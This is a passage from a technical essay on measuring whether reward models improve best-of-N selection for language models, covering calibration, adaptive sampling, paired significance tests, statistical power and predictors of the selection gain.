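Some decisions do need probabilities, and the clearest is how many candidates to draw for each prompt. If each candidate is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To make this at least C, N has to be at least

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For a 99% chance of at least one correct candidate (C = 99%), the formula gives 2 candidates when each has a probability p = 0.9 of being correct, 7 when p is 0.5, and 44 when p is 0.1. If the reward model estimates p as 0.9 but the true value is 0.3, the formula gives 2 candidates instead of 13, and the chance that at least one is correct is 51% instead of 99%. Unlike best-of-N selection, this calculation depends directly on the numerical value of the score.

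Park and colleagues found that existing process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, especially with weak generators or hard problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an expected calibration error of 11% on MATH500 and 51% on the AIME problems when it scored solutions from R1-Qwen-7B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some of this error is unavoidable because a strong generator is more likely than a weak one to reach a correct answer from the same half-finished solution, and the reward model has no information about which generator will finish it.

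To recalibrate the reward model, they generated eight solutions with each generator for each of 500 MATH training questions. They then generated eight continuations from every intermediate step and counted how many reached the right answer. Finally, they fine-tuned a small part of the reward model to predict this success rate, replacing its single output with estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.

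The training target is a low quantile because overestimating the success rate does more harm than underestimating it. An average estimate is too high for many prompts, and those prompts then get too few candidates. The loss for the 10% quantile penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the trained output should exceed the true success rate only about one time in ten.

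ECE fell for all six generators on both benchmarks. With R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, it dropped from 51% to 7%. The improvement was small where ECE was already low, as with Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 (from 9.8% to 8.6%). A variant of ECE that weights all bins equally rose slightly in two of the twelve cases. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning helped when the reward model overestimated everything, but they typically failed on AIME. They apply one correction to all scores, whereas fine-tuning can adjust for the question and the reasoning step.

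In the adaptive sampling test, the calibrated 10% quantile for the question set N, up to a maximum of 64, and the original reward model then ranked the candidates. The recalibrated scores weren't needed for the ranking. These are some of the MATH500 results, with accuracy in percent:

| Generator | Pass@1 | Best-of-64 | Adaptive N, original scores | Adaptive N, recalibrated | Mean N, recalibrated |
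|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 15 |

With the original scores, the formula allocated about one candidate per question for every generator, and the selection gain disappeared. Recalibration restored most of the gain. Across all six generators, adaptive sampling used between 23% and 64% of the full budget and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy. On AIME, it used at least 91% of the budget because the calibrated model correctly rated the problems as hard.

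Any smaller N would give part of the saving on MATH500, since the last few dozen candidates add little, so the fair comparison for Qwen-2.5-7B is a fixed best-of-15 rather than best-of-64. The 99% target refers only to having a correct candidate in the pool. Llama-3.2-1B ended at 46% because many of its problems hit the cap of 64 or had a correct candidate that the ranking missed. The formula also assigns the most candidates to prompts where correct candidates are rarest, which gives a reward model that is unreliable at its highest scores the most chances to pick a wrong answer.

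### Abstaining and confidence in the selected answer

A system that can decline to answer needs to judge how likely its selected candidate is to be correct. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses four, and declining scores zero, the system should answer only when the chance of being right is above 80%. That threshold is a probability calculated from the gain and loss, so the score compared with it must also be a probability.

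Calibration over all candidates isn't enough for this. In the same mix of prompts, where 90% of candidates for easy prompts and 10% of those for hard prompts are correct, a reward model could give a high score to 80% of the easy-prompt candidates and 20% of the hard-prompt ones, regardless of whether each candidate is correct. Over the pool, 74% of the high-scoring candidates and 26% of the low-scoring ones would be correct, so scores of 0.74 and 0.26 would have an ECE of zero.

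With 16 candidates per prompt, nearly every easy prompt and 97% of the hard prompts have at least one high-scoring candidate. Best-of-16 therefore returns nearly all its answers with a stated confidence of 0.74, but only half of them are correct. High scores predicted correctness across the whole pool of candidates because they came mostly from easy prompts. Picking the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt removes that association between high scores and easy prompts.

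The problem disappears if the scores match probabilities within each prompt and the candidates are independent draws. The average score of the selected answers then equals best-of-N accuracy, so the scores can also be used to predict the gain from selection. At N = 2, the gain is half the average absolute difference between two candidates' scores. But these conditions are much stricter than a low ECE over the pool.

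Kim and colleagues measured calibration on the selected answers. Their multi-sequence verifier is a single transformer layer that takes the generator's internal states for all the candidates as input, so its score for one answer can depend on the others. They trained it on 224 problems with 64 responses each, mostly using a 1.5-billion-parameter generator distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

For verifiers that score each candidate alone, the results on MATH resemble the example. As N went from 4 to 64, the probe's best-of-N accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.3%, but the Brier score of its selected answers worsened from 0.30 to 0.38. The Brier score of a single-candidate version of the new verifier also worsened, from 0.33 to 0.44, while the full version's stayed at about 0.30. (These values seem to be twice the usual Brier score, because a constant score of 0.75 would get about 0.19 on the usual scale,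 but this doesn't affect the comparison.) Even the full version was still not reliable. At N = 64, the ECE of its selected answers ranged from 7% to 17% over five benchmarks.

The new verifier also selected better answers, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to calibration. The invariance proof rules out probability calibration as the cause, so the ranking must have improved too. On AIME problems, the Brier score over all candidates fell by about half compared with the probe, from 0.086 to 0.039, while best-of-64 accuracy rose only from 49.0% to 51.0%. A plausible explanation for the difference is that seeing all 64 answers reveals how hard the problem is, since the answers to easy problems mostly agree. Knowing the difficulty improves every probability for the prompt without changing the rankings. The largest improvement in accuracy over the best alternative, 3.5 points on AMC12, is fewer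 than five of 134 problems.

If an evaluator can tune the threshold on labelled prompts, the scores again don't need to be probabilities. Kim and colleagues also used their verifier to stop generation early. The generator writes 64 solutions in parallel, the verifier scores intermediate answers, and generation ends when any score passes a threshold. On MATH, this matched the best accuracy of the single-candidate verifiers with less than half as many tokens. Kim and colleagues compared verifiers across the whole range of thresholds. Applying one strictly increasing function to all of a verifier's scores would change the threshold values but not the results, so the advantage again comes from better ordering, here across prompts and points in the generation as well as within a prompt.

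When a threshold must be a probability, the simplest way to calibrate the scores is to run best-of-N on labelled prompts and fit Platt scaling to the winning scores alone. The fit is valid only for the N and generator used, since changing either changes which candidates win.

### Comparing prompts and adding up votes

Using the same threshold for every prompt works only if scores are comparable across prompts. The per-prompt constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined does not affect best-of-N selection, but it can make a mediocre answer to one prompt outscore an excellent answer to another. A system that sends its least promising answers to a human reviewer would then send the wrong ones.

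In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to set the absolute level of the scores through the training data. They took 186,000 responses from real conversations with chatbots, used a language model to grade the user's next message on a four-level scale from rejection to satisfaction, and trained a reward model to predict the level. Because the labels refer to single responses, not pairs, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would make the predictions worse. On 948 held-out responses, the model separated well-received from badly received ones better than several reward models trained on preference pairs. The test labels came from the same kind of user feedback as the training labels, which favours the new model. The test also compared responses from different conversations, so it provides little evidence about best-of-N, which selects among responses to the same prompt.

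In a separate test, Peng and colleagues calibrated comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. They applied Platt scaling to the difference between the two scores, fitting it on half of a benchmark and testing it on the other half. The ECE was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for the reward model ArmoRM. Any constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels in the difference, so these comparisons can be well calibrated even if the scores are useless across prompts. They can still guide decisions about a single prompt. Keeping only the half of the comparisons with the largest score differences raised accuracy from about 78% to 87%, and the rest could go to a stronger model or a person.

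Weighted voting needs scores whose sizes are meaningful, not just their order, even within one prompt. It adds up the scores of all the candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose three candidates answer 7, with a score of 0.4 each, and one answers 9, with a score of 0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so 7 wins. Squaring every score keeps the candidates in the same order but changes the totals to 0.48 and 0.81, so 9 wins. Best-of-4 returns 9 in both cases. If the weights were raw log-odds, a vote with a negative score would count against its own answer.

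Calibrated probabilities put the weights on a sensible scale, but they don't make the total a probability. The three candidates that answer 7 are all right or all wrong together, and a total of 1.2 is above the maximum probability of 1. Kim and colleagues show how weighted voting can go wrong on an Omni-MATH problem with 16 candidates, only one of them correct. The probe gave that candidate the highest score, so best-of-16 would have returned it. Weighted voting ranked it lower because no other candidate had reached the same answer.

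## How to test whether selection helps

The direct way to test a selector is to measure its selection gain, which is best-of-N accuracy minus pass@1. An evaluator draws a pool of candidates for each prompt, scores them all, labels each as correct or incorrect, and computes both accuracies from that pool. If the two accuracies came from different candidates, a luckier draw of answers could look like a gain.

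### Best-of-k from a fixed pool

A pool of m candidates per prompt is enough to estimate best-of-k for every k up to m. The slow way is to pick k of the m at random, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat many times. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, a method for training a generator and a verifier on the generator's own right and wrong solutions, give a formula that averages over all possible subsets at once. Sort the candidates from the highest score to the lowest, number them from 0, and let αᵢ be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

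best-of-k = Σ αᵢ × C(m − i − 1, k − 1) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Candidate i wins a subset only if the other k − 1 members all come from the m − i − 1 candidates ranked below it.

Suppose four candidates rank as correct, incorrect, correct, incorrect, and k is 2. Of the six possible pairs, the top candidate wins three, the second wins two and the third wins one. The correct candidates therefore win four of the six pairs, so best-of-2 is 0.667, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. Only one pair contains no correct candidate, so pass@2 is 0.833. The gain is 0.167 out of a headroom of 0.333, so the ranking captures half of the headroom. The identity for two candidates gives the same result from a within-prompt AUC of 0.75.

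The formula assumes that no two candidates have the same score, although the worked example in the V-STaR paper has several ties. It has ten candidates, with k = 4, and a correct and an incorrect candidate share a score of 0.2. Best-of-4 comes out at 0.681 if the incorrect one happens to come first in the list and 0.710 if the correct one does. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, give a version that handles ties. If d candidates share a score and c candidates score lower, the group contributes its average correctness multiplied by

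(C(c + d, k) − C(c, k)) / C(m, k)

which gives 0.695 here. The correction matters most for judges that use only a few distinct grades.

Averaging over subsets removes the noise from choosing subsets, but not the noise from drawing the pool. In a pool of m candidates, the top-ranked one has a weight of k/m in the best-of-k estimate, so the pool should be several times larger than k. Hosseini and colleagues drew 128 candidates to estimate best-of-64, so half of each prompt's estimate depended on one answer. Fanconi and colleagues drew 16 candidates to estimate best-of-16, which leaves only one subset, so each prompt's result is either right or wrong.

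Another problem arises when an evaluator has no correctness labels and uses the judge's own score to measure quality. If the judge is noisy, the winner is partly the candidate with the luckiest score. With 16 equally good candidates and normally distributed noise, the winning score would be too high by an average of 1.77 standard deviations of the noise. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, avoid this by scoring every candidate several times. With three scores per candidate, they use two to choose the winner and the third to evaluate it, then rotate the roles. This gives an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses two scores per candidate. They prove that no such estimate exists for a selector that uses all three, unless the evaluator obtains a fresh score for the winner.

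### One difference per prompt

The next step is to test whether the measured gain is larger than chance would explain. The gain is the average of best-of-k minus pass@1 across prompts. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these per-prompt differences divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for any two models that answer the same questions. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is usually positive because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports that on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance, and a paired one needs about 8. Averaging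 over many answers per question lowers the paired threshold to between 2 and 4 points. In a test of selection, the two accuracies share their candidates as well as their questions, so pairing should help at least as much.

Resampling whole prompts, as in the earlier bootstrap for the t test, also works for the gain. But sometimes the prompts themselves are not independent. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, and Miller found that treating the translations as separate questions made the standard error too small by a factor of almost 2. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

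Papers often give a separate interval for each accuracy, and checking whether the intervals overlap can mislead readers. For Qwen2.5-7B with the sparse reward on GSM8K, Fanconi and colleagues report 85.8% ± 1.5 for a random choice and 88.8% ± 1.7 for best-of-16. The intervals overlap, because the first ends at 87.3 and the second starts at 87.1. But if the two errors were independent, the half-width for the difference would be √(1.5² + 1.7²), or 2.3 points, and the gain of 3.0 points would still be significant. The errors are almost certainly positively correlated, because both accuracies come from the same candidates. With a correlation of 0.8, the half-width would be 1.0 point.

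The normal approximation behind these intervals works well with 1,319 prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it gives inadequate uncertainty estimates on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. When answers are scored right or wrong, an exact sign test on the prompts whose results changed is a safe alternative. Suppose selection fixes five of 30 competition problems and spoils one. The gain is 13 percentage points, but six flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time.

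### How large a gain the test can find

Suppose the baseline is one randomly chosen candidate per prompt, and selection changes the outcome on 20% of the prompts. The difference in score on each prompt is then 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of about 0.2. With 1,319 prompts, the standard error is √(0.2/1,319), or 1.2 points. A measured gain must be about 1.96 standard errors, or 2.4 points, to be significant at the 5% level. A true gain of that size would reach significance only half the time, because the measured value falls below the true one as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.4 points.

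The table gives the same calculation for four benchmarks, again with 20% of outcomes changing (gains in points).

| Benchmark | Prompts | Standard error | Gain needed for significance | Gain found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Halving the detectable gain takes four times as many prompts. Finding a gain of 1 point 80% of the time would take nearly 16,000.

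Comparing best-of-k with the average accuracy of the whole pool, instead of one random pick, removes most of the noise in the baseline. For a selector with little effect, this roughly halves the variance of the measured gain, and the smallest gain that can be detected 80% of the time on GSM8K drops from 3.4 points to about 2.4. A pool much larger than k also makes the best-of-k estimate less noisy.

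Extra candidates can't reduce the error indefinitely. Miller's formula for the smallest detectable difference is

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

for 80% power at the 5% level. Here ω² is how much the true difference varies from question to question, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances that come from sampling answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. In his example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers δ from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even an unlimited number of answers would leave it at 6.6, because only more questions reduce the part that comes from ω².

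Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. If the true gain on GSM8K is 1.5 points and the standard error is 1.2, the test detects it less than a quarter of the time. Any significant estimate is at least 2.4 points, so it overstates the gain by 60% or more. If papers mostly report significant gains from small benchmarks, selection will look better than it is.

### The smallest gain worth having

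A non-significant gain doesn't prove that selection fails. The test may simply have been too weak to find a useful improvement. To draw a conclusion either way, the evaluator needs to decide beforehand how small a gain would still be worth having, and then compare the whole interval with that value. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses the same idea, with equivalence bounds fixed in advance. If the smallest worthwhile gain is 2 points, four outcomes are possible:

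| Estimated gain | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.3 to 4.7 | Selection is worth using |
| 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | The gain is real but too small |
| 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 | There may be no gain, and any gain is too small |
| 1.5 | −0.9 to 3.9 | The test can't decide |

The last two rows are both "not significant", but only the first of the two is a reason to drop the reward model. The null result that Fanconi and colleagues first reported for the Qwen2.5 models could fit either row, because they gave no interval for the difference.

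The threshold for a useful gain should depend on how much extra computation selection requires. Selecting with a reward model means generating N answers instead of one and scoring each of them, so a service that handles millions of easy questions may need a larger gain than a team that wants one correct proof. If the system will generate N answers anyway, the relevant gain is the improvement over the best selection method that doesn't use a reward model.

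### The gains in the revised paper

In their revised paper, Fanconi and colleagues report that best-of-16 beat a random choice in 26 of the 27 combinations of generator, reward and benchmark. They give a half-width for each accuracy but not for the gains.

Ten of the 26 positive gains are smaller than the half-width of the reranked accuracy alone. For example, the dense reward for Qwen2.5-7B gains 0.1 points on MedReason, where the half-width is 2.9.

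The number of significant gains depends on the correlation between the two accuracies, which is unreported. Treating their errors as independent gives a cautious count of 12 out of 27, with seven on GSM8K, three on MMLU-Pro and two on MedReason. If the correlation were 0.8 in every setting, the count would rise to 22. Computing the difference on each prompt would give the actual count, and this requires no new answers if the original ones still exist.

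With 27 tests at the 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance even if no reward model helped. Holm's procedure corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/27, the next with 0.05/26, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies the procedure to every pairwise comparison, so that users can't correct only for the ones they chose to report. About eight of the 12 gains remain significant after this correction. If the smallest worthwhile gain were 2 points, the cautious intervals would place six gains clearly above it, all of them 5.8 points or more.

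The 27 settings are not independent, so their signs can't be treated as coin flips, which would give 26 positives less than one time in a million. All nine GSM8K results use the same test questions, and the three reward models for each generator and benchmark learned from the same demonstrations. If those questions happened to favor reranking, all nine gains would be larger. Averaged over the three kinds of reward, the gain is positive for all nine combinations of generator and benchmark. This is good evidence that the rewards usually help on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence that they help in any single setting with a small gain.

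### Majority voting and the cost of scoring

Beating a random choice is a low bar when other selectors are free. Majority voting returns the most common final answer, and log-probability ranking returns the answer to which the generator itself gave the highest probability. Neither needs a reward model. Fanconi and colleagues compared both with reward ranking and reward-weighted voting, using candidates from generators that they had fine-tuned on expert demonstrations. These are the gains in points for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with the sparse reward, where a random choice is correct 70.1% of the time:

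| N | Log-probability | Majority vote | Reward ranking | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

In majority voting with two candidates, the candidates either agree or tie, so with random tie-breaking the expected gain is exactly zero and the reported 0.3 is noise. Across the six combinations of generator and benchmark, the reported gain at N = 2 ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, which gives a rough idea of how far off the other entries could be. Fanconi and colleagues report no intervals for them.

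Majority voting improves quickly once there are three candidates. Reward ranking beats it in all 18 combinations of generator, benchmark and reward at N = 2, in 12 at N = 3, in seven at N = 5 and in only five at N = 16. Unlike reward ranking, majority voting uses how often the generator reaches each answer.

Weighted voting uses both kinds of information. At N = 16 it beats plain voting in 15 of the 18 combinations, but by only 0.8 points on average, with differences ranging from −0.3 to 2.2. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the differences are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1 for the three rewards. If reward ranking were compared only with a random choice, the sparse reward would appear to add 11.3 points at N = 16, although it adds less than 1 point to voting.

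The comparison looks even less favourable after counting the compute used for scoring. The reward model of Fanconi and colleagues has the same backbone as the generator, but its final layer outputs a score for each token instead of predicting the next one. Scoring an answer therefore takes roughly as much computation as writing it, so two scored candidates use about as much as four unscored ones. In the table, a majority vote over just three unscored answers beats the better of two scored answers, 7.5 to 6.0. Weighted voting with 8 candidates uses about as much compute as majority voting with 16, and it wins in seven of the 18 combinations.

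Counting arithmetic operations overstates how long scoring takes relative to writing, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once but has to write them one at a time. A fair comparison would measure time or money on the intended hardware. It would also include the time or money spent training the reward model, which matters less the more prompts the model will be used on.

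Other reward models do better against voting. On GSM8K, Hosseini and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter verifier far outperformed majority voting up to k = 64 and had a slightly smaller lead beyond that. Combining its scores with votes didn't improve results further. They also point out that voting doesn't work for code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. For such tasks, log-probability ranking and a random choice are often the only baselines that need nothing beyond the generator's own outputs.

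### Choosing N from the whole curve

Evaluators often plot accuracy against N and choose the N where the curve looks best or levels off. An ordinary 95% interval at that N is too optimistic because they chose it partly on the basis of favorable random error. Sarkar and Baichoo instead use a simultaneous band, a set of intervals with at least a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at every N at once. Evaluators can then rule out as the best choice any N whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit on the curve, regardless of how they chose that N.

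In 925 runs on stored answers, a resampling band with a nominal 95% level missed the true curve 58 times, modestly more than the expected number of about 46. The method does not guarantee its coverage, and bands that do require far more answers. For 100 MMLU-Pro questions, 6,400 answers are enough for an unbiased estimate of the curve at every N up to 64, but a standard design needs 192,000 to guarantee a band of 3.1 points either side.

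Sarkar and Baichoo cut that cost by treating the benchmark as a fixed list of questions. At N = 64, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is correct comes from differences between questions. An evaluator who only wants the accuracy on these questions can remove that part by sampling each question equally often. Their method generates two fresh series of answers per question in each pair of rounds. It uses how often the two series disagree to estimate the remaining variance within questions, and stops extending a series once the intervals at larger N are narrow enough. On the MMLU-Pro questions, it needed 79,133 answers, which cost $1.91 to generate, compared with $4.61 for the standard design.

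That study used the average log-probabilities of its generator, gpt-6-luna, as scores. Best-of-N accuracy rose from 73.6% at N = 1 to 76.7% at N = 64, while majority voting reached 78.7% and pass@64 was 96.0%. The bands show with at least 90% confidence that pass@64 is more than 12 points above best-of-64. They are poorly suited to detecting the 3-point gain from selection, because two intervals of 3.1 points either side would overlap. A paired test at one chosen N would be much more sensitive.

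The band also covers only the questions on the fixed list. To extend it to new questions of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo add a margin that depends on the number of questions. For 100 questions and 64 values of N, the margin is about 20 points either side at the 95% level, and with 1,319 questions it would still be more than 5 points. This is a worst-case margin, but comparing it with the original band's width shows how much of that band's precision came from ignoring variation in which questions were chosen.

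An evaluator who needs only one N can avoid the band by choosing N on half of the prompts and measuring the paired gain at that N on the other half. Measuring the gain on half the prompts makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large as on the full set, but an ordinary 95% interval is then valid.

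## Which measurements predict the gain before deployment

A direct test of the selection gain covers one generator, one reward model and one task. Testing every combination of ten generators, ten reward models and five tasks would require 500 tests, so researchers look for measurements that predict the gain with less work. For two candidates, the gain equals p(1 − p)(2A − 1), so a prediction has to account for both factors. The factor p(1 − p) depends on the generator and the prompts, while 2A − 1 depends on how well the reward model ranks that generator's answers. Most of the studies below vary one factor and hold the other nearly fixed, which limits what an evaluator can conclude from their correlations.

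### Benchmark scores for reward models

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instructions. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the score is how often the reward model ranks the good one first. Guessing would score 25%. To test whether this score predicts best-of-N results, they had one generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other test sets, including GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval+, and reranked the same answers with each of 113 reward models. The correlation between benchmark score and average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

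All 113 reward models chose from the same candidates, so they all had the same random-choice baseline, and the correlation with the average gain is also 0.87. This is good evidence that reward models with higher scores tend to be better selectors. It doesn't guarantee a gain for any one of them, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the results are overall. If every best-of-16 result had been 20 points lower, the correlation would still be 0.87, but many of the reward models might have done worse than a random choice.

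The average over seven tasks also hides differences between them. The mathematics part of the benchmark correlated especially well with results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+, but correlations were lower for IFEval, which tests instruction following, and for PopQA, which tests factual recall. A reward model with a high benchmark score and a good average could still lower accuracy on one task.

Even for the average, a correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variance between reward models unexplained. The correlation is also partly due to the wide range of models in the study, whereas an evaluator usually chooses among a few strong ones. If their benchmark scores had half the spread, the same linear relationship with the same scatter would give a correlation of only 0.66. Some of the 113 models are also variants that Malik and colleagues trained with different learning rates or numbers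 of epochs, so the sample is less diverse than its size suggests.

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the most accuracy someone could lose by trusting a published correlation, considering every set of scores that would produce it. With K options to choose from, a correlation r doesn't rule out the largest possible loss unless 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K. For 113 reward models, any correlation below 0.987 is compatible with that loss.

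The threshold is so high because a small share of misordered pairs can put the worst model first. A set of 113 reward models forms 6,328 pairs. Moving the worst model to the top of an otherwise perfect ranking reverses only 112 of those pairs (1.8%), but anyone who picks the top model gets the worst selector. This is a worst case and doesn't show how likely such a mistake is. Malik and colleagues recommend their benchmark only as a guide to picking a reward model for uses like best-of-N, which is a fair reading of their result.

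### Many answers per prompt

RewardBench 2 compares responses from 20 language models and some written by people, whereas best-of-N compares answers from a single generator. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), that is closer to best-of-N. All 32 answers to each PPE prompt come from the same generator, and the 2,555 prompts come from five existing benchmarks. Gui and colleagues later used PPE in their tests of tail failures.

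Frick and colleagues trace accuracy as K, the number of candidates, goes from 1 to 32, and reduce each curve to three numbers:

- The maximum is the highest accuracy at any K.
- The end score is the accuracy at K = 32. An end score well below the maximum is a sign of trouble among the highest-scoring answers.
- The error is the average squared difference between the chosen answer and the best one available. For right-or-wrong answers, that difference is 1 only when the pool contains a correct answer and the reward model picks a wrong one. The error is therefore pass@K minus best-of-K, averaged over K, which is the accuracy that selection left unused.

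These gains will usually be larger than the ones a user would see, because Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. If 40% of a benchmark's prompts pass that filter, a gain of 10 points on them adds about 4 points to accuracy on the whole benchmark, plus a little from the rest. The test also has only about 128 prompts per generator and benchmark, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 4.4 points.

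Viola used the PPE data to examine which summary statistic best tracks a reward model's regret, which is the accuracy of the best available answers minus the accuracy of the chosen ones. Every prompt in PPE has at least one correct answer, so regret here is 1 minus best-of-32 accuracy. On any one benchmark, the reward model with the lowest regret also has the largest selection gain.

The study tested 14 scorers on five benchmarks, giving 70 combinations. One of the scorers just favoured longer answers. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, measures how well each statistic ranked the scorers. The table gives the median τ over the five benchmarks and roughly how many of the 91 pairs of scorers would be in the wrong order at that value.

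| Statistic | Kendall's τ with low regret | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over the whole pool | 0.64 | 16 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 0.66 | 15 |
| Average correlation within prompts | 0.82 | 8 |
| Pairwise accuracy within prompts | 0.86 | 6 |

Pairwise accuracy is essentially the within-prompt AUC. Two statistics that compare answers to the same prompt did clearly better than the pooled correlation. The mean maximum rank violation also compares answers within prompts, but unlike those two, it records only the worst misordering for each answer. With right-or-wrong labels, one badly placed answer can give many others the maximum penalty, so the statistic hardly distinguishes a few mistakes from many.

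Viola fixed the hypotheses before reading any scores, except for the one on average correlation within prompts, which was an exploratory addition. But the statistics and the regret come from the same answers, so the results show which statistic best summarises a completed test, but not how well it would forecast regret on new prompts.

In 30 of the 70 combinations, the reward model did worse than a rule that ignores the answers and always returns the same sample number, such as the seventeenth answer to every question. This result is less damning than it sounds because Viola used the correctness labels to choose the best of the 32 sample numbers in hindsight. The numbering is arbitrary, so every position has the same expected accuracy, pass@1, and the best one scored highest by chance.

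With about 500 prompts like those in PPE, the accuracy of one position has a standard error of about 2 points. The best of 32 positions should therefore beat pass@1 by about 4 points by chance, and a reward model that really adds 3 points would score lower than that position. Most of the 30 were probably small gains rather than losses, since Gui and colleagues found a negative tail excess in only six of their 65 combinations on this benchmark. Still, a gain below 4 points is disappointing on prompts that Frick and colleagues had filtered to leave room for improvement.

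*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) found that a reward model's accuracy better predicted the quality of a policy (a language model optimized against the reward) when the test included more responses to each prompt. This finding may not carry over to selection gains.

The same reasoning should apply, though. The chance that a test includes an answer from the top 1% of scores is 2% with two answers per prompt and 28% with 32. When N is large, best-of-N chooses from these top-scoring answers. The tail excess was slightly better than overall ranking accuracy at predicting where a cap on N would help, but it also needs a large pool of answers for each prompt.

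### Predicting the gain from the generator's answers

Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, tried to forecast the gain before running a reward model. They studied 56 configurations, each a generator of 2 to 9 billion parameters with a particular kind of further training on either mathematics or code. For each configuration, they sampled 64 answers to each of 200 labelled prompts, at three sampling temperatures, and measured the best-of-64 gain with one Skywork reward model.

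Their predictor is a linear regression on four statistics of the answers, with temperature as an additional input:

- how much the share of the most common answer varies between prompts
- the median entropy of the answers to a prompt, which is zero if they all agree and grows as they spread over more alternatives
- how much the answers to a prompt vary in length
- how early the first correct answer tends to appear, which is the only one of the four that needs labels

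To test the regression, they held out all the configurations that shared a base model and subject, fitted it to the rest, and compared the predicted and measured rankings. The rank correlation was 0.90. The next table compares predictors on the 50 configurations with complete data.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with the measured gain |
|---|---|
| Four statistics | 0.89 |
| Mean answer entropy alone | 0.89 |
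| Share of answer pairs that agree | 0.57 |
| Mean reward score | 0.57 |
| Pass@1 | −0.24 |

Mean entropy did as well as the full predictor because it is a rough measure of headroom. It can mislead when all 64 answers are different and wrong, because entropy is then high but there is no correct answer to select.

Pass@1 predicted the gain poorly, as the earlier formulas suggest it would. The possible gain rises and then falls as accuracy increases, and it also depends on how difficulty varies between prompts. With 64 labelled answers per prompt, Zhang and Li could have calculated headroom directly, as pass@64 minus pass@1. Their baselines don't include headroom, so it isn't clear whether the four statistics add anything to it.

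Reward quality may still be important. Zhang and Li used the same reward model for every configuration, so most of the variation left to explain came from the generators. When they switched to ArmoRM without refitting the predictor, the rank correlation was still 0.85, but they tested only one additional reward model. In the first version of the paper by Fanconi and colleagues, each generator had its own reward model, and headroom could not explain why reranking helped Llama3.1-8B but not Qwen2.5-3B.

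The predictor was much less reliable for code. On new answers to HumanEval problems, all of which were in its training data, the rank correlation was 0.35. When an earlier version with 18 statistics was trained without any programming configurations and then tested on them, the correlation was −0.56, so it tended to rank them backwards. A likely cause is that Zhang and Li treated two programs as agreeing if they had the same function names and argument lists, which is weak evidence that the programs do the same thing. On MATH-500, which was new to the predictor but similar to its training material, the correlation was 0.79.

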